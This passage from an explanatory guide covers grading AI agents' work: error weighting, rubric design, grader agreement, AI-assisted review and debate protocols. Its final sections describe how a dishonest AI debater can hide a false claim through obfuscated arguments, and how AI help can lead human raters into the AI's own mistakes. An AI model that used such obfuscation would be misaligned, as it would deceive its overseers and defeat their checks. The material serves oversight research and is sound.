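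3. Read the whole run once without labelling anything, and note where the agent changes its mind or returns to an earlier step.
4. Label each action +1, 0 or −1 according to what the agent knew at the time. Give 0 to a sensible attempt that fails for outside reasons, and −1 to a repeat of the same attempt with nothing changed.
5. For every −1, quote the mistake and the evidence against it. Record whether it is a new error or an inherited one, which earlier step it came from, whether the agent repaired it, and whether its effects can be undone. If there is nothing to quote, reconsider the label.
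6. Go back to the list of required actions and record each omission separately, with the last step at which the agent could still have acted. If a later step relied on a check that the agent never made, mark that step −1 as well. Don't blame the final step just because the run ended there.
7. For each new error that the agent didn't repair, ask whether correcting it alone would have changed the result, assuming the agent's other independent mistakes stayed in place. Name the earliest error that passes. If none does, list the errors that together caused the failure. Where replay is possible, try the correction several times and compare it with replaying the original action.
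8. Have a second person label a sample of runs without seeing the first person's answers. Measure agreement on the first error and the decisive error as well as on all steps, because a high figure for steps can hide disagreement about where the trouble began.

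## Weighting errors by severity and combining them into one score

The supplier run contains two original mistakes. Misreading the euros will cost the company $4,000 if it follows the advice, while the wrong contract date affects one line of the record. A grader who counts errors treats the two as equal. Many grading schemes therefore give each error a severity weight, the number of points deducted for it.

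Error counts can also hide differences in severity between AI models. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) had AI judges score the severity of mistakes in 21 models' answers to factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-Next 80B both made mistakes in about 60% of their answers, but the judges' scores imply about 9,750 major errors per million questions for Llama and 3,250 for Qwen. These estimates are based on only about 39 answers with major errors from Llama and 13 from Qwen, so the true size of the gap is uncertain.

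### How translators weight errors

Translation assessors have the most developed practice, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). An annotator marks each faulty stretch of text and assigns it a category, such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and a severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) set the point values that are now standard.

| Kind of error | Points |
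|---|---|
| Major: may confuse or mislead the reader | 5 |
| Minor: noticeable, but doesn't change the meaning | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral: a matter of the reviewer's taste | 0 |
| Passage too garbled to mark separate errors | 25 |

A passage with one major mistranslation (5 points) and two awkward phrases (1 point each) scores 7, and lower is better. Annotators mark at most the five worst errors in each passage of one or more sentences, so the score can't exceed 25. A document's score is the average over its passages and annotators.

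Freitag and colleagues fixed minor errors at 1 point, tried weights from 1 to 10 for major ones, and resampled their data to see how much the ranking of translation systems changed. They chose 5 for major errors because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart, so the weight doesn't measure harm. The general MQM standard recommends 10 points for a major error and 100 for a "critical" one. Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level because what counts as critical depends on how the translation will be used, and they were grading news for no particular reader. The critical level is worth restoring when grading translated dosage instructions.

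Professional translators applied MQM to entries from a 2020 translation contest. They ranked the human translations above every machine translation, whereas the contest's own raters had ranked some machine translations above human ones. One human translation, which paraphrased freely, came last of ten in the contest and third under MQM. Having to mark specific errors may make raters less likely to penalize correct but unusual wording. However, other professionals who only rated the passages from 0 to 6 also ranked that translation third, so expertise probably explains more of the change than error marking does.

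Major errors alone produced almost the same ranking as the full score, so the exact weight of a minor error mattered little in this comparison. It could matter when comparing two systems that rarely make major errors. Anyone who later disagrees with the weights can recompute the scores from the marked errors without reading the translations again.

Averaging over passages makes a serious error count for little in a long document. One major error in a document of 200 passages adds only 0.025 to the document's score, even if it reverses the meaning of a contract.

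### Points for what is there and for what should not be

An annotator can find an omission in a translation by comparing it with the source text. A report has no source text to compare it with, so rubrics award points for what the report should contain and subtract points for harmful content.

HealthBench, a 2025 test of AI answers to health questions from OpenAI, does both. Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation and gave each one between −10 and 10 points, leaving out zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the calculation:

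score = (points for all criteria met, including negative points) / (total of the positive points available)

A similar rubric for the supplier task might look like this.

| Criterion | Points | Does the supplier run meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends supplier B | 10 | No |
| Compares full costs in one currency | 6 | No |
| Checks both delivery times | 4 | Yes |
| Recommends the more expensive supplier | −8 | Yes |
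| Gives a wrong contract date | −2 | Yes |

The run scores (4 − 8 − 2) / 20 = −0.3, while an agent that returned a blank page would score 0. Ranking the blank page higher makes sense for a company deciding what to rely on, since wrong advice is worse than none, but the ranking is weak evidence of which agent is more capable.

The rubric also penalizes the wrong recommendation twice. A response that recommends A instead of B misses the 10 points for recommending B and loses another 8, a difference of 18 on a rubric with only 20 positive points. This may be intended, but a rubric writer who sets the two weights separately can easily overlook their combined effect.

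HealthBench averages the raw scores and only then limits the average to between 0 and 1, so a harmful answer's negative score can offset part of a good answer's score. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents that summarise clinical evidence, raises each negative score to 0 before averaging. If one run scores −0.3 and another scores 1, the average is 0.35 by the first method and 0.5 by the second. Under the second method, once penalties have reduced a response's score to 0, further harm doesn't lower it. For example, *EvidenceAgentBench* penalises refusing to answer, but a bare refusal earns no points, so it scores 0 with or without the penalty.

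*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) avoids the double penalty by giving many of its criteria four possible outcomes. Meeting a criterion earns its full points, partly meeting it earns half, omitting the content earns nothing, and getting it wrong subtracts half. One response met one of seven equally weighted criteria, partly met three and omitted three, for a score of 35.7 out of 100. If it had got those three wrong instead of omitting them, it would have scored 14.3.

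### A marking scheme for one proof

Mathematics examiners combine points, deductions and caps in a single marking scheme. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), who built the AI grader ProofGrader, include one for Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*.

In this problem, contestants must prove that a polynomial P of degree n, with no repeated roots and P(0) ≠ 0, has a root that isn't a real number. They can assume that whenever a real polynomial a₀ + a₁x + … + a_k x^k, with k smaller than n, divides P, at least one of its coefficients is zero.

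The reference solution assumes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction. It first shows that it is enough to consider k + 1 of the roots, so n can be taken to be k + 1. Removing one factor of P at a time gives n polynomials, each with a zero coefficient somewhere. Their first and last coefficients can't be zero, which leaves n − 2 places for the zero, so two of the polynomials must have a zero in the same place. Removing both of the corresponding factors from P then leaves a polynomial with two neighbouring zero coefficients. A lemma shows that such a polynomial can't have distinct roots that are all real.

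| Checkpoint | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduces the problem to n = k + 1 and sets it up | 1 |
| Shows that two polynomials have a zero in the same place | 2 |
| Deduces the two neighbouring zero coefficients | 2 |
| Proves the lemma | 2, or 1 for a partial proof |

The scheme then limits the total to 6 if the solution doesn't justify the reduction, to 5 if the lemma is flawed, and to 3 if the solution stops after the second checkpoint. It deducts one point for a minor gap, such as not using the fact that two roots differ.

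Two of the three caps usually don't change the score. A solution that misses only the first checkpoint already has 6 points, and one that stops after the second already has 3. The cap for a flawed lemma can lower the score. A solution that only partly proves the lemma but gets everything else right earns 6 points from the checkpoints, but the cap reduces this to 5 if the grader calls the partial proof "flawed".

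The printed scheme also doesn't specify the order of operations, so two graders could agree about every fault in the proof and still give different marks. Suppose the same solution also has a minor gap. If the grader subtracts the point for the gap first, 6 becomes 5 and the cap changes nothing. If the grader applies the cap first, 6 becomes 5 and the deduction then makes it 4.

A final list contains things that earn no credit: an unjustified "without loss of generality", theorems merely stated, specific examples, and the remark that P(0) ≠ 0 makes the roots nonzero. This helps keep graders from giving credit for text that only sounds like progress. The first item is ambiguous, though, because a grader might take it to mean either that the unjustified phrase earns nothing, in which case the solution loses one point here, or that a solution containing it gets zero.

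Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from the problems and reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of them to be reasonable and high-quality. Ma and colleagues told human graders to treat a scheme as a detailed reference rather than a rigid checklist, so that a valid proof by another route could still get full marks. Before using such a scheme, an overseer could try it on a few invented solutions with known faults, which would expose most of these ambiguities in minutes.

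### Ways of combining verdicts

Suppose two reports each have three parts, and a grader scores each part from 0 to 1. The first report gets 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, and the second gets 0.7 for every part. Which report is better depends on the rule for combining the scores.

| Rule | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean with equal weights | 0.77 | 0.70 | Strong parts make up for weak ones |
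| Subtract every shortfall from 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Faults are separate and their harms add up |
| Product | 0.41 | 0.34 | Every part is necessary and shortfalls compound |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.70 | The work is only as good as its worst part |
| Mean, capped at 0.6 if any part gets 0.5 or less | 0.60 | 0.70 | Strong parts make up for weak ones up to a limit |

The rules also respond differently to length. If the first report gains ten more parts that score 0.9 each, its mean rises to 0.87 and its product falls to 0.14. Subtracting every shortfall would give a negative score. The minimum and the capped score don't change. Deductions from a fixed maximum are therefore unfair to long work unless the grader applies them to each passage separately, as MQM does. A mean can favor long work, because padding can raise it.

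When each part is graded pass or fail, taking the minimum and taking the product give the same result, because under both rules the output passes only if every part does. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports results from two medical benchmarks, PhysicianBench, which requires every checkpoint in a case to pass, and HealthBench Professional, which averages partial credit. A model's percentages on the two are not comparable, even though both run from 0 to 100.

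Caps work well when some faults are disqualifying and the rest are matters of degree. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) scores conversations between patients and AI agents from 1 to 5 on several rubrics. Each rubric lists failures that force a score of 1, however good the rest of the conversation was. But somebody has to foresee those failures, and a dangerous mistake that isn't on the list gets averaged with everything else.

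A grader can also record serious failures separately, without changing the score. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) does this for AI explanations of medical check-ups. This preserves more information than capping the score, but a reader who looks only at the averages will miss the failures.

A grader can also give right and wrong final answers separate score ranges. For example, let r be the share of steps that are right, counting a neutral step as half. An output with a wrong final answer scores 0.3 × r, and one with a right answer scores 0.5 + 0.5 × r. Scores then run from 0 to 0.3 for wrong answers and from 0.5 to 1 for right ones, and the steps determine the order within each range.

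The supplier run scores 0.12 under this rule if the grader counts dependent steps as wrong, and 0.24 if the grader carries errors forward. An agent that correctly recommends supplier B but makes three harmless slips in ten steps scores 0.85, so it ranks above the supplier run. Carrying errors forward had reversed that order when the score was a plain share of steps. But the rule puts great weight on one verdict, so a flawless solution drops from 1 to 0.3 if a grader without an answer key wrongly rejects it. The rule is also hard to apply to a report with many findings and no single answer.

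### Deductions for the supplier run

Suppose a grader starts the supplier run at 10 points and uses the MQM weights, subtracting 5 for a major error and 1 for a minor one. The misread euros are a major error, and the wrong contract date is a minor one.

| What the grader charges for | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original errors only | 10 − 5 − 1 | 4 |
| Inherited errors as well, at 5 points each | 10 − 25 − 1, raised to 0 | 0 |
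| Original errors only, with a cap of 2 for a wrong recommendation | The lower of 4 and 2 | 2 |

The score of 0 is the hardest to defend. Misreading the euros is a major error because it leads to a wrong total, a wrong comparison and a wrong recommendation. Deducting points for those steps as well counts the same harm twice. Even at 1 point for each inherited error, the deductions come to 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 and the score is still 0, the same as for a run that got everything wrong.

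The same error can be more or less severe depending on the circumstances. If supplier A had quoted €30 a unit, its true total would have been $37,120. The agent would have calculated $32,000 and correctly recommended A, because supplier B charges $54,000. The misreading would then count as a minor error because it wouldn't change the recommendation, and the run would score 8.

A score of 4 is reasonable for judging the agent's skill, but not for deciding whether to use the result. Under the same scoring, an agent that wrote only "Choose supplier A" would have one major error and score 5, beating the agent that did most of the work, so deductions have to cover omissions too. Deducting 5 points for the missing cost comparison would lower the one-line answer's score to 0.

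If the company wants a single score for the advice it received, 2 is the best of the three. The company asked which supplier was cheaper and got the wrong answer, and sound work elsewhere doesn't correct that. The cap can hide improvement, since correcting the contract date would raise the uncapped score from 4 to 5 but leave the capped one at 2. An overseer who also wants to track the agent's progress can record both numbers.

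### How far graders agree on severity

Weights are useful only if graders assign severities consistently. Even among the six professional translators who scored Chinese-to-English translations for Freitag and colleagues, the strictest gave 79% more penalty points on average than the most lenient. They judged partly different documents, which may explain some of the gap. The gap is still a good reason to have the same people grade all the systems in a comparison, as these translators did.

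Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared separate rounds of human MQM annotation on translations from 2023. Two marks counted as a match if they overlapped by at least one character and had the same severity. Agreement, measured by F1, was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. Roughly speaking, fewer than half of the marks for major errors matched another annotator's. Unlike kappa, F1 does not correct for chance.

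Most of this disagreement is about whether a stretch of text contains an error, or where the error is, rather than how severe it is. When the researchers ignored severity and asked only whether the marks overlapped, agreement was still just 0.51. Better definitions of "major" and "minor" would therefore solve only part of the problem.

The best AI graders in the study agreed with people on major errors (0.43) almost as well as people agreed with each other, but their agreement with people on minor errors was only 0.17. Almaghout and colleagues ran most of the models without extended reasoning, so stronger models or settings might do better.

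In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) tested newer models on translations from Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled translations by majority vote, and Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 of them himself.

| Label | Metzger | AI panel | Both gave this label |
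|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 310 | 213 | 208 |
| Minor error | 99 | 170 | 69 |
| Major error | 91 | 117 | 85 |

Kappa was 0.559, which is moderate agreement. The panel caught nearly all the major errors but reported far too many minor ones. By Metzger's count, 96 of the 170 translations that the panel marked as having a minor error were valid. With a weight of 1 for minor errors and 5 for major ones, the panel's labels would add up to 755 penalty points and Metzger's to 554. Most of the difference comes from the panel's 26 extra major labels, which add 130 points, while its 71 extra minor labels add 71. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, and another Pali scholar might have drawn the line elsewhere.

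Adding levels to a severity scale doesn't necessarily make the scores more informative. ErrorQuake's scale has nine levels, from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for one that invents much of its content. In a pilot study, people could reliably tell only six of the levels apart. In the main study, three experts scored 519 answers. The average of their scores had a reliability of 0.85, where 1 is perfect, compared with only 0.66 for a single expert's score. When severity matters, averaging several graders' scores is therefore well worth the extra work.

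AI judges were less consistent and often too severe. An expert checked 340 answers that they had scored 2, meaning a substantively wrong claim. He would have given 33.5% of these a 0 or 0.5. The comparable rate for human graders was 13.7%. The answers scored too severely were typically correct ones that had many qualifications or rounded a number differently from the reference.

Wang recommends using all nine levels because merging them into five almost completely changed how the models ranked on one measure of severity. That seems a better reason to distrust the ranking than to keep all nine levels, since the ranking depends on distinctions that graders struggle to make. For most grading, a few levels with clear consequences should work better.

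Models can also rank the severity of errors differently from people. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), Sun, Chen and colleagues asked 25 students to rate image descriptions in Chinese that each had one error, in a person's age, gender, clothing type or clothing colour. The students rated wrong gender as worst, followed by clothing colour, age and clothing type. On a 100-point scale, they scored descriptions with the wrong colour about 16 points below those with the wrong age, while GPT-4o scored the two about equally. Of the models tested, only Doubao came close to the students' order.

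People's ranking of the errors isn't fixed either. An earlier study with a somewhat different procedure found colour errors the worst. Sun and colleagues used only a few images, and a wrong shirt colour matters little in most real work. But their results suggest that the instructions should state the severities rather than leave an AI grader to supply its own.

### Who should set the weights, and on what basis

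When somebody will act on the output, it makes sense to weight errors by the harm they could cause. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) defined severity this way for AI-written hotel descriptions on the travel site trivago. An error had a low impact if customers were unlikely to complain, medium if they might complain without asking for money, and high if they were likely to want compensation or if it put the company's reputation at serious risk. Of 60 passages that crowdworkers had marked as errors, 32 were not errors, 13 had a low impact, 13 a medium one and 2 a high one. Definitions like these are easier to apply than "major" and "minor" because they describe events that the business already knows about.

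Errors can differ in harm far more than a points scale allows. If a major error counts for 5 points and a minor error for 1, six wrong contract dates are treated as worse than a recommendation that wastes $4,000, and few companies would agree with that ranking. Raising the major weight to several hundred would fix that comparison, but minor errors would then barely affect the total. A cap or a separate record of serious failures works better for such extremes. For ordinary errors, it helps to ask the people who will use the work how many minor errors they would accept to avoid one major error.

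Repair time is a better basis for weights when an editor will correct the work before anyone relies on it. METR, for example, has estimated how long it would take to fix AI-written code. In the supplier run, redoing the currency conversion and correcting the date would each take a few minutes, so the two errors would have similar weights. This assumes that the editor will notice both. An error that is quick to fix but hard to spot should get more weight than its repair time alone would give it.

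Examiners often give more points for harder steps because they want to measure skill. That works for comparing students or models, but a step's difficulty is a poor guide to how much harm an error in it will do. Reading a currency symbol was one of the supplier agent's easiest tasks, and misreading it caused nearly all the damage.

The weights should be chosen by people who understand the consequences of errors, usually specialists in the field and those who will use the output. For *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI-built financial spreadsheets, finance experts assigned each of 129 criteria to one of four levels of importance. They also fixed each category's total weight so that a category wouldn't count for more just because it had more criteria. Documentation and formulas have ten criteria each, but documentation counts for 4% of the score and formulas for 12%. Individual criteria range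 from 0.08% for the right file extension to 10.36% for the accuracy of the final calculation.

Writing weights for every task takes a lot of expert time. *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online medical consultations, has a language model draft a rubric for each case. Physicians then correct the weights and add missing criteria over several rounds. Revising a draft is probably a good use of their time, though the draft may influence what they consider important.

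Expert weights can still be arbitrary. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its physicians gave no transparent reason for ranking one element above another, and proposes deriving rubrics from medical guidelines. Guidelines can help show that a criterion is correct, but strong evidence for a treatment doesn't by itself determine how many points a model should lose for leaving it out. Experts could add a short reason to each weight, such as "a patient could take a double dose", so that others can challenge the weight.

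Recomputing the scores with different weights shows whether the weights change the conclusion, and it requires no new grading once the verdicts exist. The check-up study gave numerical accuracy and medical safety 1.25 times the weight of its other five categories. With equal weights, the difference between the systems was almost the same, at 0.109 instead of 0.103 on a scale of 2, as expected when the weights are so close together. In the supplier example, the first run scores 9 minus the major weight, and the run with three harmless slips scores 7. The run with three slips ranks higher with any major weight above 2, so the ranking is the same whether that weight is 5 or 10.

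## How reliable human graders are, alone and with AI help

Every scoring rule depends on judgments that another grader might disagree with. Exam boards have measured such disagreement for decades, under fairly good conditions, since their examiners know the subject and have a mark scheme.

### People marking work they understand

Exam boards in England slip answers that senior examiners have already marked into each examiner's workload, typically at a rate of about 5%. The examiner doesn't know which answers these are. If the examiner's marks differ too much from the senior examiners' "definitive" marks, the board may offer guidance, require retraining or stop the examiner from marking. *Marking consistency metrics*, by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, uses 16.4 million marking records from summer 2017, nearly all from these hidden answers, to estimate how often candidates receive the grade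 that the definitive marks would give them.

The probability that a candidate got the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The probability of getting that grade or an adjacent one was above 0.95 in every qualification. Mathematics questions mostly carry few marks and have an objectively correct answer, whereas two examiners can legitimately give the same essay different marks. The study treats only one mark as right, so it understates how often candidates get a defensible grade.

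Grades were more consistent for whole qualifications than for the separate papers within them, because the examiners' errors partly cancelled out. A total can therefore be fairly reliable even when the judgments on its parts are less so. In international studies of questions worth about six marks, Rhead and colleagues found that markers agreed exactly 46% to 75% of the time and were within one mark of each other 87% to 98% of the time.

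It is less clear whether graders should mark analytically, giving each feature its own mark, or holistically, giving one overall mark. *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement* reports that examiners generally agree more on structured, analytically marked questions than on essays. But the questions differ as well as the marking method, so the method may not explain the difference in agreement. In *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026) had assessors use both kinds of rubric on undergraduate essays and reached the conclusion stated in the title. The literature review in *Standardisation methods, mark schemes*, from England's exams regulator, Ofqual, suggests that the factor most consistently linked to reliability is a clear mark scheme without unnecessary complexity.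 Adding criteria to a rubric can therefore make grading less reliable.

Going from one grader to two helps more than adding a third or fourth. Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) describes an experiment with biology scripts in which reliability improved most when the number of examiners rose from one to two. This is expected if examiners' errors are independent and equally large, since averaging two marks then cuts the typical error by 29%, averaging three cuts it by 42%, and averaging four cuts it by 50%.

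Averaging graders' scores can't remove a mistake they all make, and shared mistakes are a bigger danger when the work is too hard for the graders to judge. Even experts don't always agree. ProcessBench's annotators often disagreed about solutions to olympiad problems, although AgentProcessBench's annotators mostly agreed about agents' steps.

### CriticGPT

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of other models' answers. To create training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked for bugs that an existing critic model missed in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT on the rankings. Contractors agreed with each other more about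 a critique's quality when they had a description of a known bug.

The researchers tested the critic on inserted bugs and on natural ones, which were errors in ChatGPT's code that a contractor had already caught during ordinary rating work. Natural bugs are more realistic, but they are easier for people to spot because the sample includes only bugs that someone had already found. Inserted bugs were harder to find and more severe on average, but they differ from the mistakes models make on their own.

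Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on natural bugs and more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT also caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers spent a median of about fifty minutes per answer. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to people writing fewer comments, then to their unfamiliarity with some programming libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They note that some programmers could surely have beaten the models.

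Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs, but they also contained more nitpicks and invented bugs. CriticGPT could adjust this balance by writing 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus produces a longer critique, which lists more real problems and more false ones. The researchers didn't know which bonus size would help graders most.

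Contractors also worked in teams with CriticGPT, starting from its comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. They often deleted comments but less often added their own. The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's alone. They had fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than critiques by people working alone.

Finally, the researchers ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", mostly for tasks that didn't involve code. When the critic flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of cases confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers again without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The critic selected the answers behind the 24% figure, so the gap reflects how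 well it chose answers to recheck as well as any help it gave the reviewer.

These results provide little evidence about long outputs. The code samples were typically short and included no multi-file projects, and the researchers didn't study bugs spread over many lines. They also didn't test whether training on the assisted ratings produced a better model.

Newer work has covered longer outputs. Qi and colleagues' tests of TrajDebug included long coding runs, but the AI graders worked without people. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave people AI help with several kinds of task, including judging agents' plans and runs. Groups of three raters correctly judged 90% of detailed unsafe plans without help and 81% or 85% with it, depending on the method.

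### When the grader knows less than the model

Recchia and colleagues chose questions whose answers can't be checked as easily as code, which a programmer can run to see whether it works. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants knew that the AI was usually right, and its accuracy was 75%.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They gave an initial answer, talked to GPT-3.5 and then revised their answer. Half of them first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. A separate group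 of ten researched the questions without AI.

| Study | What people had | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 55% |
| 1 | Conversation with the AI | 69% |
| 1 | Arguments for both answers, then conversation | 73% |
| 2 | The AI's answer and online research | 74% |
| 2 | The AI's answer, its research questions and online research | 73% |
| 2 | Online research only | 73% |

Somebody who accepted every AI answer without reading it would have scored 75%, and no group did better than that. In the first study, the arguments gave no significant overall benefit, but people who read them did better on the questions the AI got wrong. This is encouraging because those are the errors an overseer most needs people to catch, but the finding came from an exploratory analysis. The research questions in the second study brought no such benefit, and experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a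 non-expert in a useful direction.

Online research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even among participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. That would be a serious problem with long outputs that are partly right, because a reader who confirms the quantity, the deadline and supplier B's total in the supplier run may come to trust the recommendation, although none of those facts supports the price comparison.

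Some people did catch the AI's mistakes. In the first study, participants gave the right answer in 72 conversations on questions the model had previously got wrong. In 20 of these, the model simply changed its answer and supported the right one. In 40 others, people drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together by questioning the model in different ways. People would have fewer contradictions to find with a more consistent model. Individual skill also varied widely. Two of the ten people who worked without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had the AI's answers.

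### Combining human and AI verdicts

An overseer can divide cases between a person and an AI according to which judges them better, instead of having the two reach a verdict together. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Their AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. They measured its confidence as the share of valid attempts that agreed with the most common verdict.

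The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. Only showing the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, significantly improved on unaided raters. This raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and accuracy was 64.0% when the verdict was wrong, compared with 61.5% without help. Showing the reasoning and verdict as well helped more when the AI was right (up to 86%) but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong.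 Showing two opposing cases, a simple kind of debate, made little difference either way.

With the quotations and a majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because some of these raters had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start, and the combined system reached 90.3% without assistance. By then the quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing people the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate.

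Shi and colleagues looked for similar gains on 3,957 items from eight datasets, chosen partly because AI models found them hard. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the items, and Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The groups were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, so a perfect method of choosing between the two would have scored 78.0%. Some of this potential gain is probably luck, because someone guessing on yes/no questions would be right on about half of the ones Sonnet got wrong.

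The methods they tried captured almost none of it. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source, even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results. This is probably because neither people's confidence nor the AI's was a good enough guide to who was right. Jain and colleagues had one task and a confidence score that tracked accuracy well. An overseer should check for both conditions before copying their method.

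With AI help, people's mistakes also looked more like the AI's. In one method, Sonnet gave raters up to three answers with reasons, in random order. On items Sonnet got wrong when working alone, human accuracy was 20.6% with this help and 36.7% without it. The study compared separate groups and did not establish that the help caused this drop, but the drop is large. It barely shows in the overall scores because people also agreed with the AI more often when it was right. Raters often missed the right answer even when it was on the list. On one set of questions about deceptive AI, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the right one.

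### Debate

Debate is meant to let a person judge an output without reading all of it. One AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and they narrow the disagreement until the judge can settle it. Irving and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a large change to a program. The attacker claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the defender traces the function step by step. The attacker disputes a step that uses a software library, and the defender cites the library's documentation. The attacker replies that the program runs a different version of the library. The judge then only has to check which version the program runs.

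In the supplier run, the attacker would dispute A's total, and the defender would show the price, the multiplication and the delivery charge behind it. The attacker would then dispute the price, and the judge would check the currency symbol on one quotation. If each round halves the disputed part, ten rounds reduce a thousand-step argument to a single step.

Narrowing a debate to one claim settles whether the answer stands but reveals little about the quality of the rest. An overseer who wants to give partial credit would need a separate debate for each claim that earns points. The opposing arguments in the studies by Recchia and colleagues and Jain and colleagues were not narrowed in this way, so the studies' weak results are not a test of the full method.

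### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate depends on the attacker being able to find the flaw. In 2020, Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into pieces so hard that nobody can tell which one is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the problem arose naturally in earlier debate experiments.

A dishonest debater can win even when both debaters know the claim is false. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that x isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into four ranges, and claims separately that each range contains no factor. One of these four claims must be false, but the honest debater can only guess which. If the guess is wrong, the debate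 moves to a range that has no factor, and the dishonest debater wins.

The judge could reject every argument whose pieces are too hard to check, but that would also reject honest arguments. Another solution is to make the defender write out the complete argument in a form a person can check. This protects the honest side but loses much of the saved effort that made debate attractive.

Prover-estimator debate gives the attacker an easier job. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, doesn't have to find the false one and only assigns probabilities. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. If she says it is too low, her reward is proportional to

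outcome − p

where p is Bob's probability that the subclaim is true, and the outcome is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If she says "too high", the sign is reversed, and if she says "about right", she gets nothing. The debate then moves on to the subclaim she picked. Human judgement decides the outcome in the last round. In earlier rounds, Bob's own probabilities for the next set of subclaims stand in for it, so Alice can profit if his estimates contradict each other. She also gets a starting reward based on how far Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

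In the example, if Bob has no idea which range contains the factor, he can give each of Alice's four claims a 75% chance of being true. He also assigns a probability to every combination of answers, so he can say that each claim is probably true but that they can't all be true. If Alice doesn't know which range contains the factor either, her average reward for saying "too low" is 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0, and it is the same for "too high", so she gains nothing by hiding a flaw that she can't find herself.

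Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that limits her average gain from a false claim and needs only moderately more computing power than her strategy does. The computing power Bob needs rises exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small.

An honest Alice can win only if she can answer every subclaim in her argument correctly and the argument is stable. Suppose errors flip the answer to each subclaim with a probability of at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if its overall verdict then flips with a probability of at most ρ × ε. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, critics would have to overturn a quarter of those favourable studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

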